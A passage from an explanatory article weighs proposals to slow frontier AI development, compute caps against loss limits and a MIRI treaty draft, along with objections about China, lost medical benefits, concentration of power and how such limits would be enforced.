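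Amodei accepts that voluntary measures aren't enough, because a single company that refused to join could put the public at risk. A government could apply the same rules to every company. It could also let rivals coordinate in some useful ways that Amodei says are legally difficult without government support, presumably in part because agreements between companies to hold back their products can violate competition law.

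To enforce a loss limit, a state would need a neutral test text, auditors with access to training code, and penalties for exceeding the limit. It would also need someone to decide whether developers had reached the milestone. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki didn't say who this would be, and companies with billions of dollars at stake shouldn't decide it themselves. A treaty would need the same things for compute, along with national laws, a chip registry and an international inspectorate.

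The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Larsen and Lifland belong, thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down today, with almost no preparation. A reader objected that no law allows this, and it seems true that no federal law gives officials a general power to stop a training run. Congress would probably have to grant that power first.

### Objections to a cap

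#### Some states would refuse

A treaty can't bind a country that doesn't sign it. For most countries this may not matter much, because they have few advanced chips and members could refuse to sell them more. But China already has many AI chips and makes more of its own, so it could train far above $10^{24}$ FLOP whatever other countries did. The MIRI draft therefore needs China as a founding member.

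Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. Amodei proposes that democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows, and protect that lead by tightening controls on chips, rented compute and distillation. Those controls may make it harder to win China's cooperation later. Still, there has been some contact with China, and in his November essay Amodei mentions American steps to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

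#### People would lose the benefits

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even roughly right, a long halt would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models, and many specialised models would fall below the cap, AlphaFold 2 by a wide margin. The larger version of Evo 2 would exceed it, so a treaty would need exemptions to protect some medical research.

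The case for a delay depends on how people would use the time. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of advanced AI. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument supports a time-limited delay better than an indefinite ban.

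#### A few organisations would gain power

Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why anyone should let the industry police itself, and points out that the company calling for restraint was winning the race. A compute cap could make that lead permanent, because companies that already had models trained with far more than $10^{24}$ FLOP would keep them, while no newcomer could legally train a rival. A loss limit would have the opposite effect, since the leaders would reach it first and the others could catch up.

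The MIRI draft would also give governments a great deal of power over individuals. It provides for interviews and for monitoring where AI researchers work. Independent courts and public reporting could limit abuse in some countries, but a treaty that depends on China's participation can't rely on those safeguards everywhere.

#### Methods would keep improving

Under a loss limit, companies could keep looking for better ways to train and save them for later. Progress could then jump when the limit rose or when one company broke it. Somebody might also steal the unused methods and apply them immediately. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that pacing should therefore restrict AI research itself, and he preferred limits on compute.

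Larsen and colleagues also worry that a loss limit could lead to a later burst of progress, but they still support one. They argue that the burst would do harm overall only if it outweighed the time gained beforehand, and that developers might lift the limit gradually or never lift it. They also want to limit progress in pretraining methods.

That would be very hard to enforce. Patel and Han measured years of improvements in recipes and data with runs of no more than $10^{19}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft. However, some of the methods that matter most in large runs show their value only at larger scale. A compute cap would ban the biggest tests of those methods, while a loss limit would let companies use their idle chips for experiments.
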